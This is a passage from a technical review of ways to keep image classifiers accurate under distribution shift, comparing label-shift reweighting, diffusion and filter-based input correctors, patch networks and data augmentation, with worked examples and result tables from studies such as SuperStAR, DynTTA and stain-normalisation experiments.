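Some work has tried to make diffusion-based correction faster, since redrawing an image in many steps takes far longer than classifying it. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) works on a compressed version of the image and trains a second model to imitate many denoising steps in a few. It reports higher accuracy than DDA in much less time. The editor learns from clean images and artificially corrupted copies, which applies the main idea of data augmentation to the corrector instead of the classifier. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists this method alongside DDA and CloudFixer, which extends diffusion-based correction to 3D point clouds, the sets of measured points that laser scanners produce.

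To choose better among possible restorations, SteeringTTA denoises four copies of the input in parallel and periodically replaces weak candidates with duplicates of strong ones. Its score first favours candidates whose predicted probability stays on the classes that seemed likely for the uncorrected input, and later those whose probability is concentrated on one of these classes. On ImageNet-C images at level 5, its accuracy was 31.57%, against 31.07% for DDA. The difference is a net 38 images out of 7,500 from a single run, so it could be chance.

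A variant that used the true label as its score, which no real system could do, still reached only 33.45%. On fog it scored 18.2%, below the 21.4% for the uncorrected images. The problem on fog is evidently the candidates, because even perfect selection can't yield a clear image if all four are foggy.

Two papers from 2026 move away from correctors that work independently of the classifier. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* applies diffusion to the input and the classifier's raw output scores together, instead of restoring the input first and classifying it afterwards, and tests this on images and speech. *Dance Across Shifts* rejects the denoising in DDA and SDA as too slow for deployment. It uses synthetic images to guide continual updates to the model while it is in use, and reports that this raised average accuracy across the 15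 ImageNet-C corruptions from 39.7% to 55.9%. That gain is larger than any diffusion corrector above achieved, though the starting classifier was different.

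## Correcting predictions when inputs and weights stay fixed

Much of DDA's success comes from averaging two predictions, which changes neither the image nor the classifier's weights. Correcting the predictions is enough to fix some faults. But such a correction can use only the information the classifier has already extracted. If a foggy image of a dog and a foggy image of a cat produce the same output probabilities, a rule that uses only those probabilities must give both images the same label.

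### New class frequencies

Label shift is the clearest case for correcting predictions, because nothing is wrong with the images. A classifier's probabilities depend partly on how common each class was in training. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p_{\text{old}}(x \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)},$$

and the same equation holds for the new data. Under label shift each class still looks the same, so $p_{\text{old}}(x \mid y) = p_{\text{new}}(x \mid y)$. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

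$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}.$$

The last fraction is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The correction therefore multiplies each probability by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one, then divides by the total. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives the same derivation, although its appendix misprints the assumption as an unchanged $p(y \mid x)$, under which the predictions would need no correction.

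Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of cancerous and benign images gives a new image a 0.60 probability of being cancerous, at a clinic where 20% of images are cancerous. The weight is $0.20/0.50 = 0.4$ for cancerous and $0.80/0.50 = 1.6$ for benign, so the corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.60}{0.4 \times 0.60 + 1.6 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.24}{0.88} \approx 0.27.$$

The top label changes to benign. In effect, an image now needs an original score above 0.80, rather than 0.50, to count as cancerous.

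The corrected probability can be useful even when the corrected top label isn't, because the better label depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. About 27 of every 100 images with this score are cancerous, so labeling them all benign raises accuracy by removing 73 false alarms, but it misses 27 cancers. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag every image with a corrected probability above 1/11, or about 0.09, which includes this one.

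Zhang and colleagues found that when a few classes dominated the new data, reweighting raised accuracy slightly but significantly lowered average recall, the mean of the accuracies within each class. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed.

### Estimating the frequencies without labels

An owner who has labelled a random sample of deployment data can estimate each class's share by counting the labels. With 400 labels, a measured share of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the corrected probability given above would be between 0.22 and 0.32. An owner without labels has only the classifier's own output to estimate the shares from.

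Counting predicted labels gives a biased answer. Take a classifier that detects 70% of cancerous images and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. If 40% of new images are cancerous, it flags $0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 31\%$ of them. But the source test set supplies both rates, so the owner can solve for the true share:

$$\frac{0.31 - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05} = 0.40.$$

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, compute the class weights for any number of classes as $\hat{w} = \hat{C}^{-1}\hat{\mu}$. The confusion matrix $\hat{C}$ holds the share of source examples with each combination of predicted and true label, and $\hat{\mu}$ holds the share of new inputs that receive each predicted label. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that uses the classifier's full predicted probabilities instead of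 its top labels.

The method works with a biased or inaccurate classifier as long as $\hat{C}$ has an inverse. With two classes, the inverse doesn't exist if the classifier flags both equally often, and the estimate becomes too imprecise to use well before the two rates are equal. With 400 new images, the 31% has a margin of error of 4.5 points, and dividing by 0.65, the difference between the two rates, increases it to 7 points. If the rates were only 10 points apart, the margin would be 45 points.

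The main alternative is expectation maximisation (EM), which Saerens and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2002. It starts from the old frequencies, reweights every prediction, takes the average result as its new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. One round is not enough because the original probabilities still reflect the old frequencies. For four images with cancer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and an old share of 50%, the estimate moves to 45%, then 42%, and eventually settles at 38%. A real estimate would need hundreds of images.

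EM uses the classifier's probabilities without correcting them, so it needs a calibrated classifier, one that is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.80. Many networks are overconfident, and a common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled source data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling leaves the average class probabilities biased, which matters because EM depends on those averages. The paper corrects this bias by adding an offset for each class.

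Zhang and colleagues compared the estimators on CIFAR-10 with randomly drawn class frequencies. In one example of their severe setting, six of the ten classes each made up less than 1% of the data. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, multiplied by 1,000, with 2,500 labelled source images for calibration.

| Error of estimated weights | Severe shift, uncalibrated | Severe shift, calibrated | Moderate shift, uncalibrated | Moderate shift, calibrated |
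|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 50.1 | – | 9.2 | – |
| Confusion matrix (RLLS) | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

RLLS is a stabilised version of the confusion-matrix method. LEIP, Zhang and colleagues' own method, first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then works through the rest from most to least confident, reweighting each by the frequencies counted so far and adding its top label to the count. Since each class made up about a tenth of the source data, an error of 14.1 means an estimated class frequency is typically off by about 1.2 percentage points. Calibration halves the error for EM. Without calibration, the confusion-matrix method was the safest choice.

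Retraining seems to offer no advantage over these corrections under pure label shift. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), EM on calibrated outputs beat classifiers retrained with class weights. Zhang and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that the effect of such weights fades as a deep network keeps training.

All of these estimates fail if the inputs within each class no longer look the same as before. Suppose 10% of images at a new hospital are cancerous, but a different stain makes the classifier flag 20% of benign images instead of 5%. It then flags 25% of all images, and the formula above gives a cancerous share of $(0.25 - 0.05)/0.65 \approx 31\%$, about three times the true figure. Reweighting by this estimate makes the classifier flag even more images, when it already flags too many. A labelled sample from the new hospital would reveal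 the problem.

Class frequencies can also change while a classifier is in use. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) includes a version of EM that updates its estimate of them as predictions arrive.

### Models behind a web service

EM needs only output probabilities, so it can correct a model's predictions without access to its weights. But a general-purpose model has no old class frequencies to divide by, because it was never trained on the user's task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, use the model's average prediction on unlabelled development examples instead. They tested this on Jev, a hosted model released in September 2026, which takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option.

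Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It matters, for example, to a bank that sends a customer's message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. Across 50 simulated changes in class frequencies, EM lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. The effect was not statistically significant on three other datasets. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error far more.

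EM could not have done much better on hate speech, where Jev's calibration error was already 27.9 points before any shift. Jev also rounds probabilities to two decimals. Depending on the dataset, the true label gets a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, and EM cannot correct these because reweighting a zero leaves it at zero.

### Using an auxiliary prediction to change the label

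Sometimes the right label depends on a fact that the classifier doesn't report. Suppose it reads a shape on a scanned page as a 6. If the page is upside down, the shape is really a 9. A second network can estimate the orientation $a$, and the system can combine the two:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, a).$$

Suppose the shape is a 6 with probability 0.95 if the page is upright and 0.05 if it is upside down. The second network, trained on equal numbers of upright and upside-down pages, outputs a 0.60 probability that this page is upright. The probability that the shape is a 6 is then $0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.59$.

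The frequency formula from the cancer example can also correct the orientation estimate. If the rest of the batch suggests that only 20% of pages are upright, the formula lowers the probability that this page is upright from 0.60 to 0.27. The probability of a 6 then falls to 0.30, and the final label becomes 9, although the image and the classifier haven't changed.

If the system gets the orientation of a 6 or a 9 wrong, it almost always gets the label wrong too. If it acts on the more likely orientation and is right a fraction $q$ of the time, its accuracy on 6s and 9s is $0.95q + 0.05(1-q)$, or 86% for $q = 0.9$. Treating every page as upright does equally well if 90% of pages are upright. The estimate therefore helps only if it is wrong less often than pages are upside down. A wrong orientation doesn't affect the label of an 8, which looks the same either way up. A wrong batch frequency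 is more dangerous than a single wrong estimate because it affects every page in the batch.

Similarly, the system can use an estimated corruption type to judge how far to trust a particular answer. The owner corrupts labelled source images and records which classes the classifier confuses under each corruption. Suppose huskies are three times as common as wolves, and the classifier answers "wolf" for 90% of wolves in any weather, but for 5% of huskies in clear weather and 50% in fog. The answer "wolf" is then right 86% of the time in clear weather but only 38% of the time in fog, so the system should change "wolf" to "husky" in fog. If the corruption estimator mistakes a clear image for a foggy one, the system will change a "wolf" answer that was probably right. Fog persists from one video frame to the next, so pooling the estimate over neighbouring frames would remove many of these mistakes.

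In the master's thesis *Adopting Misclassification Detection and Outlier Modification to Fault Correction in Deep Learning*, Chu (2022) corrects predictions using pairs of classes that the classifier confuses, without identifying the corruption. The method changes a predicted label only if the input looks like an outlier, to avoid disturbing correct predictions. It raised accuracy by at most 2.12% on four public datasets.

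### DART: refining predictions in unbalanced batches

*Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) introduces DART, which learns to correct predictions based on the class frequencies in each batch. It corrects errors caused by BNAdapt, a test-time adaptation method that replaces the averages stored in a network's normalisation layers with averages from the current batch. BNAdapt can remove a change that all the images share, such as a tint. But if most of the images are trucks, it can also remove the features that trucks share, and the network starts to mistake trucks for cars. Jang and Chung found that these confusions follow similar patterns under different corruptions, so a network can learn in advance how to reverse them.

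Before deployment, DART trains a small two-layer network on labelled source images, in batches with widely varying class frequencies. For each batch, this network receives the average prediction and a measure of the predictions' confidence. It outputs a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that adjust the classifier's raw scores $f(x)$:

$$q = \text{softmax}\big(f(x)\,W + b\big),$$

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. Class-frequency reweighting is the special case in which $W$ changes nothing and $b_y = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$. A full matrix can also move score between particular classes, such as from "car" to "truck".

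DART needs the confidence measure because the average prediction is misleading under severe shift. As one class came to dominate, the average prediction at first moved away from an even split between classes. Once that class was more than about 50 times as common as each of the others, the predictions were so uncertain that the average moved back toward an even split. A batch of almost all trucks could therefore look balanced.

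The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with level-5 corruptions, for three ratios between the most and least common class.

| Accuracy (%) | Balanced | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.7 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| BNAdapt | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.0 |
| BNAdapt with DART | 85.2 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Tent | 86.3 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| Tent with DART | 86.5 | 86.7 | 88.2 |

At a class imbalance of 100 to 1, DART raises BNAdapt's accuracy by 18 percentage points. DART reached only 81.9% without the confidence measure and 80.7% with the vector $b$ alone, so simple frequency weights would not have been enough.

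The imbalance, however, barely affected the unadapted network. DART's lead of about 14 points over it is roughly the lead BNAdapt has on balanced data, so the gain comes mainly from the new normalisation averages, and a network with new averages is no longer strictly frozen. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs without added corruption, BNAdapt with DART scored 85.6% at 100 to 1, below the unadapted network's 88.3%. On ImageNet-C, when one class at a time was 5,000 times as common as each of the others, BNAdapt scored 8.4% and a version of DART for many classes raised this to 11.5%, still below the unadapted network's 18.0%.

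### In-N-Out: auxiliary information that requires training

Auxiliary information can also come from outside the image. For example, a satellite photograph comes with a location, which can be used to look up climate records for most places. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests two ways to use such information in training. The first gives the information to the classifier as an extra input. The second pre-trains the network to predict it from the image, using unlabelled data from both old and new regions, and then trains the network on the real labels.

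In one task, the network learned to recognise cropland in three US states and was tested on two others. In the other, it learned to classify land cover outside Africa and was tested in Africa.

| Accuracy (%) | Cropland, source | Cropland, shifted | Land cover, source | Land cover, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary information | 94.5 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| As an extra input | 95.3 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 54.8 |
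| As a pre-training target | 95.1 | 91.6 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| In-N-Out | 95.5 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

The extra input improved accuracy on source data but reduced it in new regions. Coordinates are accurate everywhere, but what a network learns about crops at one longitude may not hold at another. When Xie and colleagues removed the coordinates and kept only the vegetation data, accuracy in the new states rose to 1.5 points above the baseline.

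In-N-Out combines the two uses. A model that takes the extra input assigns labels to unlabelled source images, and the pre-trained network then trains on those labels and the real ones. The finished classifier doesn't receive the auxiliary information, so the gain comes entirely from training, and the owner of a frozen classifier can't get it by attaching climate data to the output. A frozen classifier could still suffer the harm, because a rule that adjusts its labels by location could fail in a new region for the same reason as the extra input. Extra inputs can also help. In a third task, predicting gender from photographs of celebrities, attributes such as a beard or make-up raised accuracy on shifted images from 72.6% to 77.4%.

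### Averaging over altered copies

Averaging over altered copies, often called test-time augmentation, requires no training. The system makes $K$ versions of an input that should all have the same label, such as the original, its mirror image and a few crops, and averages the predictions:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\big(y \mid T_k(x)\big).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a dog a 0.45 probability of "dog" and 0.55 of "cat". It gives "dog" 0.70 for the mirror image and 0.56 for a crop. The average of the three "dog" probabilities is 0.57, so the averaged prediction is correct.

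Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithmic loss of the average, $-\log \bar{p}(y)$, is never greater than the average loss of the copies. It can still be greater than the loss of the original. If the classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.90 on the original, but 0.30 and 0.20 on two crops that cut off the head, the average is 0.47, and a correct answer may become a wrong one.

Averaging also can't remove a fault that all the copies share, such as the fog in every crop of a foggy photograph. DiffAug's copies do differ in how much of the corruption remains, but averaging over them helped only ResNet-50, not the vision transformer.

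### Patch networks

Correcting the final probabilities can't recover evidence that the classifier's inner layers have already lost, but a small added network can act on earlier stages. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) leaves all the original weights unchanged and adds a gate and a patch. The gate predicts whether an input will be misclassified and which stage of the network is responsible, and the patch's output is added to the output of that stage. The patch has 3% to 9% as many weights as the original network. Because it works on internal signals, it can't be added to a model that is available only through a web service.

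An automatic search chooses the patch's structure, using unlabelled deployment images and tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The patch then trains on a small set of labelled failures (100 in the CIFAR-10 tests) and the source images that trigger the gate.

The next table covers only images that the original network got wrong, as DeepRepair's own tests did. The table's figures are not comparable with DeepRepair's because those tests used 1,000 failures for the repair.

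| Accuracy on former failures (%) | AugMix | DeepRepair | PatchNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet, average of 15 corruption types | 26.1 | 31.2 | 37.4 |
| WideResNet, average of 15 corruption types | 24.2 | 31.9 | 35.1 |
| DenseNet, average of 15 corruption types | 25.6 | 32.2 | 34.4 |
| DenseNet, pixelation | 39.0 | 15.3 | 47.6 |
| DenseNet, impulse noise | 22.8 | 43.4 | 31.7 |
| WideResNet, JPEG compression | 18.8 | 29.0 | 21.7 |
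| WideResNet, all 15 types mixed | 34.6 | 29.9 | 30.3 |

PatchNAS had the best average when it repaired one corruption type at a time, but retraining on augmented data did better on several individual types. AugMix led by 4 points on WideResNet when all 15 types were mixed. One small patch may lack the capacity to correct so many different faults.

Normal images that don't trigger the gate keep their old predictions exactly, but those that trigger it pass through the patch and can come out with a wrong label. In most of the tests, a randomly chosen failure had a better than 90% chance of getting a higher gate score than a randomly chosen normal image, but the chance was only about 80% in the worst case, brightness changes on AllConvNet. Fang and colleagues report that PatchNAS had the highest overall accuracy on clean and corrupted images combined, though its accuracy on the clean ones could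 still have dropped slightly.

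## Accuracy when both routes are tested on the same data

Most of the experiments above compare data augmentation or input correction with no remedy, or with a weak version of the other. InputReflector, for instance, did about as well as data augmentation, but that augmentation consisted only of blurred copies. Choosing between the routes requires results on the same inputs for each one alone and for both together, since an owner can put a corrector in front of a retrained classifier.

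### What a fair test needs

A fair test has four arms:

- the original classifier
- the classifier retrained with augmentation
- the original classifier with a corrector in front of it
- the retrained classifier with the same corrector in front of it.

All four arms need the same architecture and the same test inputs, and both classifiers need the same amount of training. Nothing should be tuned on the test set, including the corrector's thresholds and the strength of the augmentation. The two remedies should also use the same information about the shift, so if the corrector was trained on noisy images, the retrained classifier should be too. This last condition is easy to break without noticing, and most of the tests below break it.

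Write $A_0$, $A_{\text{aug}}$, $A_{\text{cor}}$ and $A_{\text{both}}$ for the four accuracies. The interaction,

$$I = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{aug}} - A_{\text{cor}} + A_0,$$

is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains. It is negative when the remedies overlap and positive when each makes the other more useful. DiffAug with ResNet-50, for example, had a positive interaction of about 2 points. An owner who has already decided to retrain can ignore $I$ and look at $A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{aug}}$, which is what the corrector still adds.

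Interactions are hard to measure on small samples because they combine the errors of four accuracies. With a separate sample of 400 inputs for each arm and accuracies near 50%, the margin of error on $I$ is about 10 points. Running every arm on the same 400 inputs usually reduces it. Retraining adds more randomness because two networks with the same recipe but different starting weights make different mistakes. The accuracy of each retrained arm should therefore be averaged over several training runs.

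### Filters in front of six ResNet-50s

The SuperStAR experiments of Lin and colleagues come close to this design. They put the same filter-choosing system in front of six ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and five with different kinds of augmentation. The next table gives the four arms for AugMix, averaged over the five severity levels of ImageNet-C. The interactions are calculated from the accuracies because three of the published differences don't match the accuracies beside them. For DeepAugment on shot noise, for example, the published gain is 1.24 points, but accuracy rose only from 58.21% to 58.46%.

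| Accuracy (%) | Neither | SuperStAR only | AugMix only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31.11 | 43.44 | 41.90 | 50.87 | −3.36 |
| Shot noise | 28.61 | 42.81 | 41.78 | 50.93 | −5.05 |
| Impulse noise | 26.57 | 39.36 | 38.78 | 47.49 | −4.08 |
| Speckle noise | 36.09 | 49.26 | 50.61 | 56.94 | −6.84 |
| Contrast | 35.56 | 37.69 | 48.96 | 49.85 | −1.24 |
| Brightness | 65.17 | 65.72 | 67.35 | 68.46 | +0.56 |
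| Snow | 30.51 | 29.28 | 37.89 | 36.85 | +0.19 |

On Gaussian noise, correction alone raises accuracy by 12.33 points and AugMix alone by 10.79, but the two together raise it by 19.76, less than the sum of 23.12. More than half of this shortfall is expected, because each method leaves fewer errors for the other to fix. Correction alone removes 18% of the errors and AugMix alone removes 16%. If each removed the same share of the errors left by the other, the joint accuracy would be 52.3%, compared with 54.2% if the gains added up. The measured accuracy is lower than both, at 50.87%, so in some images the filters probably also remove noise that the AugMix network had already learned to ignore.

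Despite the overlap, adding SuperStAR to AugMix raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 9 points, so someone deploying a classifier on noisy images would want both. On low contrast, nearly all of the gain comes from AugMix. On snow, AugMix alone is the most accurate option, and SuperStAR lowers accuracy for all six networks by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

How much the corrector helps depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. The next table gives one average for the four noise types and another for the six other types on which SuperStAR changed the result (snow, frost, brightness, contrast, spatter and saturation).

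| Accuracy (%) | Noise, uncorrected | Noise, corrected | Other types, uncorrected | Other types, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.6 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| PuzzleMix | 39.1 | 46.8 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| AugMix | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| NoisyMix | 53.2 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| DeepAugment | 59.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 53.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 56.8 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

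On noise, correction raises the ordinary network's accuracy by 13 points but the DeepAugment network's by only half a point. On Gaussian noise, DeepAugment's accuracy rises from 59.07% to 59.48% with correction. On the other six types, correction changes average accuracy by at most 0.3 points, whereas augmentation adds between 6 and 13.

Whether correction matches augmentation on noise depends on the augmentation used. In the first table, SuperStAR and AugMix are about equally accurate, but SuperStAR was trained on noise and AugMix was not. NoisyMix was also trained on noise, and without any correction it scores 53.2% on the noise types, almost 10 points more than the ordinary network with SuperStAR. The five augmented networks are also 0.7 to 1.7 points more accurate on clean images, so a little of their lead may come from better training in general.

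In the last two rows, DeepAugment is the best training scheme for noise without correction, but DeepAugment combined with AugMix is 2.5 points better with correction. A developer who picked the best network first and then added SuperStAR would miss the best pair. The ranking may change because the DeepAugment network copes better with noise than with the smoothing that denoising leaves behind.

Results on combined corruptions are consistent with this explanation. When Lin and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with a change in brightness, SuperStAR lowered the DeepAugment network's accuracy from 51.3% to 49.8%, but raised the accuracy of the network with both augmentations from 43.0% to 52.2%. With AugMix alone, the interaction on this pair was +1.3 points. SuperStAR changed nothing on any of the six networks when Gaussian noise was combined with low contrast, although it had helped the ordinary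 network with each corruption separately.

The two methods differed much more on CIFAR-100-C, which applies similar corruptions to small photographs in 100 classes. On Gaussian noise, SuperStAR raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 21.1% to 26.8%, while AugMix raised it to 47.9%. Together they reached 51.1%. SuperStAR was at some disadvantage because Lin and colleagues reused the policy from ImageNet and retrained only the decision tree. SuperStAR did not change accuracy on clean images, but AugMix lowered it from 81.1% to 76.3%.

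### The same alterations in the classifier and in the corrector

SuperStAR and AugMix prepared for different faults. Enomoto, Busto and Eda (2022), in *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions*, give both routes the same preparation. Their corrector, DynTTA, is a small network that looks at an image and chooses settings for a list of operations, including rotation, contrast, sharpening and filters that remove fine or coarse detail. It then blends the results:

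$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, O_k(x, m_k).$$

Here $O_k$ is an operation, $m_k$ its strength and $w_k$ its share of the blend. For a noisy photograph, DynTTA might weight a smoothed copy at 0.7 and a higher-contrast copy at 0.3, so a pixel with values of 120 and 140 in the two copies comes out as 126. AugMix builds its training images in a similar way but picks the weights at random, whereas DynTTA learns them from the classifier's errors, which pass back through the frozen classifier as they did in AdapterNet. Unlike AdapterNet, DynTTA doesn't need labelled images from the deployment site, because it trains on labelled source images that a program has altered.

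In one set of experiments, those alterations came from AugMix, so Enomoto and colleagues could compare a classifier trained on AugMix images with a frozen classifier whose corrector was trained on them. The table shows the results on photographs of birds, averaged over 19 corruption types that were not used to train the classifiers or the correctors. MLP-Mixer and DeiT are newer kinds of image network than ResNet-50.

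| Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Neither | DynTTA only | AugMix only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.58 | 51.97 | 61.75 | 62.39 |
| MLP-Mixer | 71.20 | 72.74 | 74.37 | 75.46 |
| DeiT | 66.48 | 67.37 | 70.28 | 70.35 |

On all three networks, training the classifier on AugMix images raised accuracy two to four times as much as training the corrector on them. This is perhaps the fairest comparison of the two routes. The classifier can adjust all its layers to the altered images, whereas the corrector can only change pixels. Adding DynTTA to a network trained with AugMix raised accuracy by 1.1 points for MLP-Mixer but made almost no difference for DeiT.

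AugMix lowered accuracy on clean images for the two newer networks, by about 0.5 points for MLP-Mixer and 1.0 for DeiT, but raised it by 0.8 for ResNet-50. DynTTA left ResNet-50's clean accuracy almost unchanged.

Correction did much better when the corrector had been trained on corruptions similar to those in the test. Enomoto and colleagues also trained DynTTA on 15 of the corruption types and tested it on the other four, which were related kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. ResNet-50's accuracy was 48.4% with neither method, 58.0% with DynTTA alone, 60.0% with AugMix alone and 65.5% with both. However, the AugMix classifier had not been trained on those 15 types. Training it on them might have raised accuracy as much as adding DynTTA did, so the 5.5-point gain could come from the extra information rather than from correction itself.

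On ImageNet-C, DynTTA trained on a combination of AugMix and DeepAugment images raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 39.6% to 44.9% across all 19 corruption types and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. The 5.3-point gain is nearly twice SuperStAR's average gain of about 2.8 points, although the two studies used different copies of the network.

### Turning a correction into an augmentation

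A corrector also provides information about the shift. If DynTTA gives most of the weight to a filter that removes fine detail, the shifted images probably contain too much of it, such as grain. To choose augmentations, Enomoto and colleagues run DynTTA on a sample of shifted images, rank the operations by average weight, and add the inverses of the top ones to AugMix's list. In this example, the inverse is a filter that keeps only the fine detail, so the retrained classifier learns to cope with images dominated by it. The inverse of a rotation or a contrast change is another rotation or contrast change. The procedure needs no labels for the shifted images.

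The comparison used PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles. A ResNet-50 trains on one style, and its score is its average accuracy on the other three. The generic retraining used 13 operations from the AugMix code, and the targeted retraining replaced four of these with operations identified using DynTTA.

| Accuracy on the other styles (%) | Trained on art | Trained on cartoons | Trained on photos | Trained on sketches | Average |
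|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.3 | 77.2 | 45.5 | 24.7 | 55.7 |
| Generic retraining | 75.6 | 79.0 | 47.1 | 32.8 | 58.6 |
| DynTTA, frozen classifier | 78.7 | 80.8 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 61.0 |
| Targeted retraining | 78.0 | 79.9 | 52.8 | 37.6 | 62.1 |

Here correction beat generic augmentation by 2.4 points on average, the reverse of the result on birds. A change from photographs to sketches is a much larger shift than noise or blur, and generic augmentation may not alter the training images enough to prepare the classifier for it.

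Targeted retraining was slightly more accurate than correction, but Enomoto and colleagues chose its four operations using a small sample of the test styles, which they left out of the final evaluation. The corrector in the third row had never seen those styles. The result therefore shows that a few hundred unlabelled deployment images might be worth collecting before retraining, but not that retraining is better than correction. An owner could also put DynTTA in front of the retrained classifier, but the PACS results don't include that combination.

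### Tissue slides from nine laboratories

A much larger experiment has studied the hospital example. Pathologists usually dye tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades vary between laboratories. Stain augmentation varies the colours of the training images, while stain normalisation, a form of input correction, converts every image to one standard set of colours.

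Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, tested augmentation and normalisation in nearly every combination. They trained networks on slides from one Dutch hospital for four tasks: finding dividing cells in breast tissue, finding tumour cells in lymph nodes, finding epithelial cells in prostate tissue, and sorting colorectal cancer tissue into nine types. The data came from nine laboratories. Nine test sets had colours unlike those of the training slides, including one from the same hospital that was stained and scanned differently. They ran each of the 38 combinations five times on each task, training 760 networks in total.

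The measure is the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four of the 38 combinations form a four-arm test, and all four include rotated and mirrored training images. In the table, the normaliser is a neural network trained to restore the original colours of heavily recoloured slides. The augmentation slightly changes the strength of each dye and varies brightness, contrast, shape, noise and blur.

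| Average AUC | Lymph node (4 sets) | Breast (1 set) | Prostate (2 sets) | Colorectal (2 sets) | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.643 | 0.965 | 0.628 | 0.629 | 0.672 |
| Normalisation only | 0.936 | 0.969 | 0.860 | 0.916 | 0.918 |
| Augmentation only | 0.961 | 0.996 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.949 |
| Both | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.946 |

The gains from augmentation and normalisation overlap almost completely. Augmentation alone raises the average AUC by 0.277, normalisation alone by 0.246, and both together by 0.274. Some of this overlap arises because AUC cannot exceed 1. But SuperStAR still helped most of the augmented networks on noise, whereas adding normalisation to augmentation here gains nothing on average. Both methods address the same problem, colour, and either one fixes most of it.

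Tellez and colleagues also ranked all 38 combinations. Augmentation alone ranked first, with a mean position of 1.2 over the five repetitions. Both remedies together averaged 4.1, normalisation alone 23.6 and neither 37.6. The ranking makes normalisation alone look worse than it is, because many combinations have an average AUC between 0.92 and 0.95, so a small difference in AUC can lower a combination by many places.

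The choice of normaliser mattered a lot. Without colour augmentation, two classical methods, one that separates the dyes mathematically and one that matches colours through a lookup table, both averaged 0.867. Converting the slides to greyscale gave 0.863. A style-transfer method averaged 0.733 and scored only 0.124 on the slides from Utrecht, far worse than guessing. The lookup table did best on colorectal images from Heidelberg, where it reached 0.945 with colour augmentation, while the best method overall scored 0.895. A laboratory that can label some of its own slides should therefore test the candidates on them.

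Tellez and colleagues recommend strong colour augmentation without normalisation and light augmentation with it. Their ranking supports the first recommendation only for changes of hue and saturation, where strong augmentation had a mean rank of 4.7 and light augmentation 17.4. For changes to the individual dyes, light augmentation ranked first and strong augmentation had a mean rank of 8.1. Colour augmentation lowered performance on the hospital's own slides by less than 1% on average.

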